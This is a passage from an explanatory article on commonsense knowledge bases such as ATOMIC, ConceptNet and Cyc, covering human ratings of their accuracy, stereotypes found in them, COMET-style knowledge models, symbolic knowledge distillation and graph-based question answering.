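English scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons, which the team attributes to the smaller amount of training text in other languages. Reporting bias may also contribute, since someone writing in Arabic for Egyptian readers has less reason to explain an Egyptian custom than someone writing in English for foreigners. If so, the English version may favour what outsiders find distinctive. The team didn't systematically test for stereotypes, though the evaluators had no such concerns about most of the content they reviewed. The scores measure only what GPT-4o wrote, not how many customs it left out.

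The team also tested whether adding relevant statements or chains from the graph to each prompt helped smaller models answer multiple-choice questions about local customs. Compared with the same models' unaided answers, average accuracy on questions about Indonesia rose by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the language and format of the added material. On questions about 13 Arab countries, it rose by 0.4 points with single statements in Arabic but fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points with the other versions. Egypt was the only Arab country in the graph, so much of the added material may have described the wrong country.

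The graph helped more with writing. Three small models wrote short stories in English set in China, Indonesia or Egypt, and human raters judged the stories written with the graph more faithful to local customs in all nine combinations of model and country. Llama 3.1's stories set in Egypt improved the most, with their average rating rising from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10.

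## How accurate are the entries, and what errors do they contain?

Human judges accept roughly nine in ten entries from ATOMIC, ATOMIC 2020 and the everyday part of ConceptNet, but fewer than half of the entries that software extracted from text for TransOMCS. Judges can accept an entry that is only sometimes true, so these figures measure how much of each resource is plausible rather than how much a program can rely on.

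### The 2020 ratings

Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 random triples from each of the four resources and put the relations into ordinary English, so that xWant became "as a result, PersonX wants". The 173 raters had first passed a paid test on six triples. Three of them judged each triple, choosing one of four grades:

- always or often true
- sometimes true, or likely
- far-fetched or never true
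- invalid, meaning that it makes no sense

Raters accepted a triple by giving it either of the top two grades, and the majority decided. They could also decline to judge a triple if it was too unfamiliar. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out the triples without a judgement.

| Resource | Accepted | Rejected | No judgement | Accepted, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
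| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% | 93.4% |
| ConceptNet (commonsense subset) | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 92.2% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 89.8% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% | 43.8% |

The raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Raters declined to judge some triples because judging them required specialist knowledge, as with (klebsiella, PartOf, bacteria), or because they named a specific person, as with (singh, CapableOf, bring key). They also hedged on some that probably should have been rejected, such as (dandelion, UsedFor, love). TransOMCS had the most such triples. Even among its top-ranked 1 percent, raters accepted only 65.3 percent.

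ATOMIC 2020's lead over ATOMIC in accuracy is not statistically significant, and it depends on the averaging method. The published figure matches a simple mean across the 23 relations, which counts Causes, with 376 triples, as much as ObjectUse, with 165,590. Weighting each relation by its number of triples lowers ATOMIC 2020's accuracy to about 88 percent, level with ATOMIC's.

### Differences between relations

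In ConceptNet, raters accepted 96.3 percent of UsedFor triples but only 77.5 percent of HasA triples and 71.9 percent of PartOf triples. ATOMIC 2020 probably inherited this weakness. Its MadeUpOf relation, which combines ConceptNet's MadeOf and PartOf with some of HasA, had an acceptance rate of 75.4 percent.

ATOMIC's own relations were rated in two rounds. The table breaks down the original ratings, which Sap and colleagues collected, and compares them with the 2020 ratings.

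| Relation | ATOMIC, original ratings | ATOMIC, 2020 ratings | ATOMIC 2020, 2020 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| xReact | 95.2% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| xIntent | 91.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% |
| xWant | 90.9% | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| oReact | 86.1% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| oEffect | 84.6% | 86.3% | 91.5% |
| xEffect | 83.9% | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| oWant | 83.1% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| xNeed | 82.0% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| xAttr | 78.4% | 91.0% | 87.7% |
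| Average of these nine | 86.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |

The two sets of ratings have similar averages, but the individual relations rank differently in each. Descriptions of PersonX (xAttr) came last in the original ratings and second in the 2020 ratings of the same resource. This may be because a worker who would not call "responsible" a valid answer might still agree that the caller is sometimes seen that way.

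Chance also affects the acceptance rates. Most of ATOMIC 2020's xEffect triples come directly from ATOMIC, yet the two resources' rates for xEffect differ by more than six points. Each ATOMIC 2020 rate is based on only about 130 triples (3,000 spread over 23 relations), so the 80.8 percent for xEffect has a margin of error of about seven points.

### What "accepted" means

Suppose that 60 percent of people who quit their jobs are happy afterwards and 40 percent are unhappy. (The numbers are invented.) ATOMIC could then contain two opposite entries:

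```
(PersonX quits PersonX's job, xReact, happy)
(PersonX quits PersonX's job, xReact, unhappy)
```

Both are sometimes true, so raters should accept both, and a resource made up entirely of such pairs could score 100 percent. More generally, suppose raters accept a reaction r to an event e if its probability is above some threshold t. They will accept both r and its opposite whenever

$$t < P(r \mid e) < 1 - t$$

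If "sometimes" means more than 10 percent of the time, a reaction and its negation both pass whenever the reaction's probability is between 10 and 90 percent. If it means more than 50 percent of the time, they can never both pass.

Cyc's test is stricter, because a default rule has to be true unless something specific overrides it. Neither entry about quitting would pass. An ontologist would have to find out when each one holds, and might write that people are happy to leave a job they hate. Cyc also doesn't allow two statements that directly contradict each other in the same microtheory.

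The 2020 ratings don't show how many of ATOMIC's entries would pass as defaults, because the second grade combines "sometimes", which is too weak for a default, with "likely", which may be strong enough. Most accepted triples about social events received this grade, while those about physical things received "always or often" slightly more frequently. Hwang and colleagues consider this a strength. They favoured knowledge that depends on circumstances because they expected language models to cover certainties better.

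The English wording of a relation also affects how often raters accept its triples. For HinderedBy, raters judged only whether an event "can be hindered by" something, and they accepted 96.9 percent of the triples. For xEffect, they judged the much stronger claim that "as a result, PersonX will" do or experience something. The gap between the two acceptance rates therefore doesn't show that workers know more about obstacles than about effects.

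Raters accepted 82.3 percent of ATOMIC 2020's ObjectUse triples, 14 percentage points lower than for ConceptNet's similar UsedFor relation. Some ObjectUse triples record deliberately unusual uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. The raters judged whether each use was true or likely, rather than merely possible, and marked some of the unusual ones as far-fetched.

In principle, Cyc holds its statements to a higher standard of truth than ATOMIC does, but outsiders can't tell how often they meet it. The main outside reviewers of Cyc found no systematic public evaluation to draw on, so they give no accuracy figure.

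### Four kinds of error

Raters did not record why they rejected a triple, so the 2020 study can't show which errors are most common. Examples from the resources suggest that different ways of building them lead to different mistakes.

| Error | Where the design encourages it | Example | Would a rater of single entries notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sense confusion | ConceptNet | A path from "computer" through "drive" to "have license" | Usually not |
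| Missing context | ATOMIC and ATOMIC 2020 | Someone who "runs out of steam" is "lazy" | Usually not |
| Vague or meaningless tail | TransOMCS and other extracted resources | (democrat, Desires, matter) | Often |
| Over-general rule | Cyc, GLUCOSE and Abstract ATOMIC | Anyone who calls a health professional wants a filling | Only if "sometimes true" isn't enough |

Word-sense confusion is hard to detect because people reading a triple naturally choose the meaning that makes it true. For example, the error in the path from "computer" to "have license" appears only when a program joins the triples.

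Missing context causes similar problems in ATOMIC 2020. For "X runs out of steam", it records that X needed to do something tiring first, that X is "lazy", and that the event can come after X exercises in the gym. Raters could accept each of these entries, but a program that combined them would label someone lazy for being tired after a workout.

Vague tails are easier to catch, and they probably explain many of the rejections for TransOMCS. Over-general rules do more damage than a bad triple, because a program applies them to every case that fits. They also occur in resources outside the table. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* quotes a ConceptNet statement that a ball is round, which is false of a rugby ball. Another ConceptNet statement is that surfing the web begins with switching on a computer. That was a good default when volunteers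 began writing such sentences in 2000, but most people now carry a phone that is already on.

In a doctoral thesis on commonsense knowledge, Tuan Phong Nguyen argues that some resources have low precision because they draw on noisy web pages, and that others have limited coverage because crowdsourcing is hard to expand. Nguyen also criticises plain triples for leaving out cultural context, such as the fact that tipping is uncommon in Japan. Better raters would not solve this, because a plain triple about tipping has no field for the country.

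### Stereotypes

Commonsense resources can also record prejudice as common sense. ConceptNet contains the triples (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing). A rater could accept the first as sometimes true because some lawyers are dishonest, even though it is unfair as a generalization.

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how common such statements are in ConceptNet 5.7 and in GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences from the web. They did this in three steps:

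1. They listed 329 words for groups of people and related terms, covering origin, gender, religion and profession, and collected the statements that contained them. This gave more than 100,000 triples from ConceptNet and about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB.
2. They turned the triples into sentences and hid the words for the groups, so that prejudice in the measuring software would not affect the results.
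3. Two programs labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. One measured sentiment, or how positive the wording is, and the other measured regard, or how well the sentence reflects on the group.

Mehrabi and colleagues classed 4.5 percent of ConceptNet's statements as positive or negative by sentiment and 3.4 percent by regard, compared with 36.5 and 38.6 percent in GenericsKB. These figures include flattering generalisations, such as that British people are brilliant, as well as insulting ones. The rates also varied widely between groups. For some words, up to 17 percent of ConceptNet's statements showed negative regard.

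These percentages are rough estimates. When crowd workers labelled 3,000 of the ConceptNet statements, they agreed with only 34 percent of the regard program's labels of prejudice. They agreed with 53 percent of the sentiment program's, but that program missed about three quarters of the statements they considered prejudiced. The workers agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa of 0.38. ConceptNet's overall rate may also be low partly because much of it is dictionary material, which is mostly neutral.

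Models trained on ConceptNet can reproduce its prejudices. Mehrabi and colleagues tested COMET, a language model trained on triples to generate new ones. They paired each of the 329 words with each of 34 relations and collected ten answers per pair, about 112,000 in total. One answer was (mexican, Causes, poverty). For words about religion, an average of roughly 25 percent of the answers showed negative regard.

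ConceptNet is probably not the only source of these answers. COMET was built from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and the experiment didn't separate the influence of that text from ConceptNet's. The prompts may also have contributed, because asking what a nationality "causes" invites a generalisation that a volunteer might never have written. A story-writing model trained on ConceptNet and ATOMIC showed a similar pattern. For some religious terms, up to 60 percent of its sentences were negative.

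To reduce the problem, the team removed every ConceptNet triple that either program had labelled positive or negative and retrained COMET on the rest. Crowd workers then rated 3,000 triples from the old and new models.

| Measure | Original COMET | COMET trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, according to workers | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Neutral, by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral, by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
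| Quality (whether triples were valid), according to workers | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The filter made the answers slightly more neutral, but quality fell by about six points. Quality may have fallen partly because the filter also removed harmless triples, since plenty of ordinary knowledge is positive or negative. For example, a program that looks for negative wording could reject a triple saying that funerals cause sadness. Having people check the triples avoids this problem but costs much more. Hwang and colleagues did this for three of the ConceptNet relations they imported.

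### How far do people agree about common sense?

Majority votes are most convincing when nearly everyone would give the same answer. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) measured how often that happens, using 4,407 short statements, including 581 from ConceptNet and 697 from ATOMIC. The rest came from news stories, political emails, aphorisms and online participants. Each of 2,046 people, almost all in the United States, judged 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

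The researchers gave each statement a score m, which combines consensus, c, with awareness, a:

$$c = 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert \qquad m = \sqrt{c \, a}$$

Here p is the share of people who agreed, and a is the share who correctly predicted the majority's answer. Consensus is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they all agree or all disagree. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 predicted that most people would agree. This gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a score of 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that 80 percent of success is showing up, which gives a consensus of 0.14.

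The median score was 0.70, which would mean that about three quarters of people gave the same answer to a typical statement if everyone had predicted the majority correctly. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* also tested how stable the scores were by repeatedly splitting the participants into two random halves. The scores from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of that instability is chance, because each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, but the 2020 comparison of resources used only three.

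Three votes reveal little about a disputed entry. If a share p of all possible raters would accept it, the chance that at least two of three random raters do so is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

An entry that 60 percent of people would accept therefore passes about 65 percent of the time, and one that 40 percent would accept passes about 35 percent of the time. These errors partly cancel out in an average over 3,000 triples, so the overall acceptance rates are more reliable than the judgment on any one entry.

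This probably affects ATOMIC more than ConceptNet's statements about objects. ATOMIC is mainly about social life, and statements about social life scored lower than those about the physical world. Factual statements also scored about nine points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. A more varied group of American raters might not make much difference, since CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article from the research group behind the study, reports little variation by race or political leaning. The study can't show how much people in different countries disagree.

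Whiting and Watts also looked for sets of beliefs that many people share. Since nobody could rate all 4,407 statements, they trained a program on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the other 8.9 million or so. According to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Ruomeng Liu's 2024 slides for a reading group, only about 8 percent of people shared the same beliefs about a quarter of the statements in a sample of 50, and almost nobody shared beliefs about half of them. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

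People can agree on most individual statements even if few of them agree on a long list, so that conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds. For example, if 80 percent of people give the most common answer to each of 12 statements, and their answers are independent, only 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 7 percent, will give the most common answer to all 12. Similarly, most entries in a knowledge base can be acceptable to most people even if nearly everyone would reject some of them.

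Disagreement also limits tests of machine reasoning, because they often allow only one correct answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers in commonsense benchmarks.

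## Can a language model fill the gaps in a knowledge base?

A language model trained on triples can write plausible inferences about events that no contributor considered. In the main test of such models, from 2020, human judges accepted 84.5 percent of the best model's answers, about seven points below the rate for the human-checked entries it was trained on.

A longer list of events would not close the gaps, because ordinary words combine into too many events. In a hypothetical example with just 500 verbs, 1,000 objects and 20 settings, if only 1 percent of the combinations made sense, there would still be 100,000 events, about four times as many as ATOMIC has. Circumstances multiply them further. An entry for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" doesn't cover the case where PersonX has just spilled PersonY's first cup and so has a different motive.

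A knowledge model takes any head and relation as text and generates a tail one word at a time instead of looking up the event, so it can produce a tail for an event that is missing from the training data. Because it can do this for any input, its usefulness depends on how many of the tails are correct.

### ATOMIC's first networks

Sap and colleagues trained the first such models on ATOMIC. They used 80 percent of the events for training and divided the rest equally between tuning and testing. They kept events with the same first two content words in the same set, so "drinks coffee at work" could not be in the test set if "drinks coffee at home" was in the training set.

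In each model, an encoder turned the event into a list of numbers, and a decoder turned the list into a written answer. The simplest version had a separate encoder and decoder for each of the nine relations. Others shared an encoder between related ones. The best version used one encoder for voluntary relations, such as xIntent and xWant, and another for involuntary ones, such as xReact.

For each question, each model gave its ten most likely answers. Judges accepted 47.9 percent of the best model's answers, compared with 86.2 percent of the entries people had written. Having to give ten answers made the test harder for the models, since people could stop after one or write "none".

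### How COMET works

In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which had already learned to predict the next word in a large collection of writing, a stage called pre-training. They then continued its training on triples.

The input is a triple written as a sequence. For ATOMIC, the sequence has the words of the head, then a special symbol for the relation, then the words of the tail. One training example is (PersonX goes to the mall, xIntent, to buy clothes). For ConceptNet, the team wrote the relations in English, so IsA became "is a".

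The model sees the head and the relation and has to predict the tail. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid s, r, o_1, \ldots, o_{i-1})$$

Here s is the head, r is the relation, and $o_1$ to $o_n$ are the words of the tail. P is the probability the model gives each correct word, based on everything before it. Suppose the model gives "to" a probability of 0.8, "buy" 0.5 and "clothes" 0.25. The probability of the whole tail is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.0. The loss covers only the tail, so the model learns to answer questions about the events it is given rather than to generate new events.

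After training, COMET could write triples such as this one, which was not in its training data:

```
(PersonX eats pancakes, xReact, satisfied)
```

COMET also made mistakes. When PersonX "spoils somebody rotten", it gave the intention as "to be mean", perhaps because "spoil" and "rotten" are usually negative words.

The table shows the percentage of answers that judges accepted for ATOMIC's relations. The last column repeats the original ratings of the human-written entries.

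| Relation | Best 2019 network, top ten | COMET, top ten | COMET, single answer | Human-written entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | 61.3 | 68.3 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| xNeed | 49.8 | 64.2 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| xAttr | 52.6 | 57.5 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| xEffect | 46.8 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.9 |
| xReact | 71.2 | 76.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 |
| xWant | 52.4 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| oEffect | 26.5 | 29.0 | 61.2 | 84.6 |
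| oReact | 36.0 | 37.7 | 69.8 | 86.1 |
| oWant | 34.7 | 44.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Average | 47.9 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 86.2 |

The first two columns give the fairest comparison between the two models, and COMET leads there by about nine points. When it gave only one answer, COMET came close to the human-written entries on needs, wants, intentions and PersonX's feelings, but it was much worse on effects. The top-ten scores for other people are low partly because the right answer is often "none". A model can give "none" only once in a list of ten, so the other nine answers are usually wrong.

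On ConceptNet, judges accepted 91.7 percent of COMET's answers. This test was easier because its questions came from the 1,200 triples with the highest confidence. About 59 percent of the generated triples were not in the training data, but some of these were only shorter versions of triples that were. For example, COMET generated "doctor can save life" after training on "doctor can save person life".

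### The 2020 comparison

Hwang and colleagues tested knowledge models trained on four resources. They divided each resource so that no head appeared in both the training and the test data. Each model completed 5,000 randomly chosen prompts, each a head and a relation. Human judges rated the answers on the four-grade scale the team also used for the resources themselves.

The team trained two existing language models, GPT2-XL and BART, on the triples. GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and BART has about 400 million. The team also tested GPT2-XL without this extra training, giving it each question as an English phrase to complete. The table shows the percentage of answers that judges accepted.

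| Resource | GPT2-XL, not trained on triples | COMET (GPT2-XL) | COMET (BART) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 36.6 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| ATOMIC | 38.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 |
| ConceptNet subset | 50.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| TransOMCS | 28.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 73.0 percent on ATOMIC 2020. COMET, a model more than 400 times smaller, scored about 12 points higher, so Hwang and colleagues concluded that good triples were still valuable in the age of very large models. But COMET trained on more than a million triples, while GPT-3 was given only five examples of each relation. GPT2-XL was given none, so its score isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's either.

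The largest reported improvement was for HinderedBy, the relation for obstacles. Judges accepted only 1.3 percent of GPT2-XL's answers, or about five out of 378, compared with 85 percent for COMET (BART). It seems more likely that GPT2-XL didn't interpret the prompt as a request for an obstacle than that it had learned almost nothing from its training text about what stops people from doing things.

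Training on TransOMCS made both models worse than GPT2-XL was without such training. Fewer than half of the triples in TransOMCS are acceptable, so the models learned from many bad examples.

The gain was 25 points on ConceptNet, compared with 48 on ATOMIC 2020. Hwang and colleagues took this as a sign that language models already express taxonomic knowledge fairly well. People often write that a mango is a fruit, but reporting bias means they write much less about ordinary events. This plausibly explains why GPT2-XL started about 14 points higher on ConceptNet, but not why COMET (BART) finished nine points lower. The ConceptNet subset also covers uses, locations and causes, so the result doesn't measure taxonomic knowledge alone.

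### Does training add knowledge or teach the model to express it?

Training on triples might help so much because it gives the model knowledge that it lacked. Or the model might already have most of the knowledge from pre-training and learn from the triples only what kind of answer each relation requires, which Hwang and colleagues call learning an "interface".

They lean towards the second explanation because none of the test heads appeared in the training data, so whatever the model had learned about those events must have come from ordinary text. This argument is weakened by the fact that different heads can describe nearly the same situation. A model trained on "PersonX calls the police" has already learned much of what it needs for "PersonX dials 911".

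Models without pre-training provide better evidence, because they learn only from triples. Hwang and colleagues trained such a version of BART on ATOMIC 2020, and judges accepted 54.9 percent of its answers, about 30 percentage points less than with pre-training. In an example from Bosselut and colleagues, the only triple about mangoes in the ConceptNet training data stated that people use them for salsa. COMET still generated (mango, IsA, fruit), while the version without pre-training generated (mango, IsA, spice). "Spice" is a reasonable guess from the salsa triple alone, so "fruit" must have come from GPT's pre-training text.

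Bosselut and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. A pre-trained COMET trained on 10 percent of ATOMIC's triples, nearly 640,000 fewer than the full set, matched the wording of human answers about as closely as a version trained on all of them without pre-training.

Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, went much further and used only three examples of each relation, 69 in total. They reasoned that so few examples could teach a model the format but hardly any knowledge about the thousands of events in the test. These are the percentages of answers that judges accepted on ATOMIC 2020:

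| Model | No examples | Three examples per relation | All training triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36.6 | 40.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 | 39.9 | 71.7 | not tested |
| T5-11B | not tested | 75.7 | 86.4 |

T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, needed only 69 examples to come within 11 points of its fully trained score. The GPT-3 result is even stronger evidence for the interface explanation. Putting the three examples in GPT-3's prompt raised its acceptance rate by almost 32 points. The model's parameters did not change, so it must already have been able to produce most of these answers.

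Some of GPT-3's remaining errors also look like misunderstandings of the question. When asked how someone would describe a person who wants to learn to swim, it answered "a good idea", which is a sensible comment on the plan but doesn't describe the person.

Da and colleagues then examined which parameters changed when they trained T5 models on small numbers of examples. Most of the change was in the attention layers, which control how a model combines information from different words, and in the half of the network that generates the output. The feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store much of what they learn, hardly changed. This fits the interface explanation, but the evidence is indirect. A small change to a parameter can have a large effect, and a model trained on at most 300 examples per relation could store little that was new.

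GPT2-XL fits the pattern less well. Three examples per relation raised its score by less than four points, while the full training data raised it by 36. The model may have learned less during pre-training than the larger models, or it may need more examples to learn the format. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021), Xiang Lorraine Li, Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues controlled for superficial clues that can give away the answers to test questions. They found that, for the models of 2021, neither increasing model size nor giving the models a few examples was enough to reach human-level performance. This is another reason not to assume that pre-training supplies everything.

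The evidence suggests that large models mainly learn to express knowledge they already have, but that the triples also add some. The version of BART without pre-training had only the triples to learn from, and more than half of its answers were still acceptable.

### Symbolic knowledge distillation

If a large model already contains the knowledge, it can write the triples itself. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, by Peter West and colleagues, tested this with seven of ATOMIC 2020's relations: the six about PersonX and HinderedBy. The method has four steps:

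1. GPT-3 reads ten sample events, chosen at random from a set of 100, and writes more like them. This produced 165,000 events.
2. A smaller version of GPT-3 writes ten inferences for each event and relation, after seeing ten examples of that relation. Removing duplicates and fragments left about 6.5 million triples.
3. People judge 10,000 of the triples, and a second model, the critic, learns to predict their verdicts. Software then discards the triples that the critic considers least likely to be acceptable.
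4. GPT2-XL trains on the triples that remain.

The distillation is called "symbolic" because the small model learns from triples, which are written statements that people can read and filter. In ordinary distillation, the small model instead learns to copy a large model's probabilities.

The team estimated that generating the 6.5 million triples cost $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for the roughly 600,000 human-written triples with the same relations. Judges initially accepted fewer of GPT-3's triples than of the human-written ones, but accepted more of them after the critic had filtered them. To measure variety, the team removed triples whose wording overlapped heavily with another answer to the same question and counted the rest, which are listed in the table as "varied triples".

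| Collection | Triples | Accepted | Varied triples | Share varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 (seven relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.56 million | 92% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 4.38 million | 68% |
| GPT-3, lightest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 3.68 million | 72% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.00 million | 80% |

The researchers had worried that the critic would keep only safe, similar statements. The strictest filter did remove more than half of the varied triples, but varied triples made up a larger share of what remained. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may tend to use the same few sentence structures when it writes nonsense, so removing the nonsense also removes repetition.

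The filter also discarded many acceptable triples. The unfiltered collection contains about 5.1 million of them, and the strictest version about 2.4 million. Judges would therefore have accepted roughly two thirds of the 4 million triples that the strictest filter discarded. The lightest filter lost only about 0.6 million acceptable triples, and its output still had a higher acceptance rate than the human-written triples.

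Variety also differs between relations, which overall figures don't show. Before filtering, GPT-3 wrote more than a million xReact triples with only about 2,000 different reactions. ATOMIC 2020 has about 12,000 in just 62,000 triples, so its workers' free answers cover a much wider range of feelings.

Besides catching clumsy phrasing, the trained critic learned to reject triples whose two halves make sense separately but not together, such as one in which PersonX can't find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt.

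In the last step, the team compared models on 1,000 questions about events from ATOMIC 2020's test set:

| Model | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, not trained on triples | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| GPT2-XL, trained on unfiltered GPT-3 triples | 78.4% |
| GPT2-XL, trained on ATOMIC 2020 | 81.5% |
| GPT2-XL, trained on strictly filtered GPT-3 triples | 87.5% |

The small model did better than GPT-3 even when it learned only from GPT-3's unfiltered output, possibly because GPT-3's good answers followed patterns that were easier to learn than its mistakes, which varied from one answer to the next. The researchers left the reason open. They also got answers from GPT-3 the same way as in the second step, which suggests that the small model beat the smaller version of GPT-3, not the largest one.

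### What current models can write

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 use different tests for different kinds of knowledge, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

For encyclopedic knowledge, *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. The model first wrote triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the things those triples mentioned, and so on for ten rounds. This produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects and cost $14,136 in fees, or about 0.014 cents per triple. A manual check of 100 triples found 75 percent correct and 14 percent incorrect, while an automated check of 1,000 found 75.5 percent correct and 19.5 percent incorrect. The rest could not be judged, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

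A model writing freely has no fixed list of names, so it can enter one person twice or merge two people into one entry. GPTKB v1.5 initially had 220,000 categories, which fell to 32,000 after software merged equivalent ones. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a method that disambiguates entities, relations and categories while the model is still writing. The resulting knowledge base has 38.4 million triples about more than a million entities.

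Neither collection contains everything its model could have written. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which describes a tool for building such knowledge bases on any topic, calls the written statements a "lower bound" on what a model contains, because the wording of the prompt affects the output. The tool's output includes false statements as well as true ones by design, because its purpose is to inspect the model.

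In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) had models write everyday generalisations linking two given sentences. If one sentence describes a woman with a big grin and the other says she has been shot, a useful generalisation is that people who have been shot usually show signs of injury or distress. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each statement from 1 to 10, with at least 9 needed to pass. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 64 percent of statements passed on simple image captions and 57 percent on harder passages, compared with 44 and 38 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

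For these scores, the judge rated how helpful each statement was for working out how the two sentences are related, although Jayaweera and colleagues describe the scores as a measure of factuality. A true but unhelpful statement would fail, so the results probably understate how often the models wrote something true.

Acceptance rates are higher for inferential knowledge. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, for example, they were 81 to 97 percent for GPT-4o's English statements. In the personality collection by Li and colleagues, raters gave the model-written inferences an average coherence score of 1.78 out of 2.

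Models also seem to do better on the physical world than on social life when they judge statements instead of writing them. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Mistral-Large scored 85.7 out of 100 on physical statements and 79.1 on social ones. These scores depend on agreement with people, and people agree less with each other about social life, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model knows less about it.

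### Does the 2020 ranking still hold?

There seems to be no published rerun of the 2020 test with current models. A comparison by Li and colleagues is only weak evidence that small, specially trained models still do better, because it measured how many words each answer shared with a reference answer. That measure rewards imitation and gives low scores to correct answers in different words. Models with about a billion parameters or fewer, trained on the personality collection, shared about twice as many words with its reference answers as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini did. But other language models had written those reference answers, and the small models had trained on more than 468,000 entries in the same style, while the large models were given one example.

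GPT-4o's results suggest the ranking has probably changed. Its acceptance rate for England, 96.6 percent, is 12 points higher than COMET (BART)'s in 2020, and GPT-4o is no longer among the strongest models. But the two tests differ. GPT-4o chose its own events, which is easier than answering questions about someone else's, and only two people per country judged the statements.

A small knowledge model can still be useful to someone who needs millions of answers, even if general models now give better ones. COMET (BART), for example, is small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card.

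## Do these resources improve machine reasoning about everyday events?

ConceptNet and ATOMIC raised the scores of language models from around 2019 on tests of everyday reasoning, but the largest gains came on tests that researchers had built from the same resources. Experiments with newer models show smaller or less certain benefits.

### Four ways to use a resource

A resource can enter a question-answering system in four main ways:

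1. Retrieval. The program looks up triples that connect the question to a possible answer and adds them to the model's input. For example, (book, AtLocation, library) becomes "book at location library".
2. A graph network. The program collects the concepts and edges around the question and the answer. A neural network turns this small graph into a list of numbers, which the program combines with the language model's output.
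3. Extra training data. The model trains on sentences or practice questions made from triples, and looks nothing up afterwards.
4. A logic engine. The program derives the answer from rules, as Cyc does. A language model may translate between English and logic.

ATOMIC is harder to retrieve from than ConceptNet. In *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) point out that ATOMIC's event phrases, which contain "PersonX" and blanks, are hard to match to the wording of a question. In the results they report, they use ATOMIC only as training data.

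### One question, step by step

KagNet is a program that adds ConceptNet to a language model. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, give the example "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" Suppose that one of the options is "eye strain". (This option and the path scores and triples below are invented.)

1. The program looks for ConceptNet terms in the question. A simple word match finds "sitting", "close", "watch tv", "watch", "tv", "sort" and "pain".
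2. It searches for paths of up to three edges from each of these terms to the terms in the answer.
3. It scores each path by multiplying the plausibility scores of its triples, and drops most paths that score below 0.15. Two triples with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.63, so that path stays. Three triples with scores of 0.5 give 0.125, so that path goes.
4. It turns the remaining graph into numbers and calculates a score for the answer.
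5. It does the same for the other options and chooses the one with the highest score.

The first step has already gone wrong twice. "Sort" is only part of the phrase "what sort of", so any path from it is noise. "Close" means "nearby" here, but the same node also covers shutting something. The program might therefore find this path:

```
(close, RelatedTo, eye)
(eye, RelatedTo, eye strain)
```

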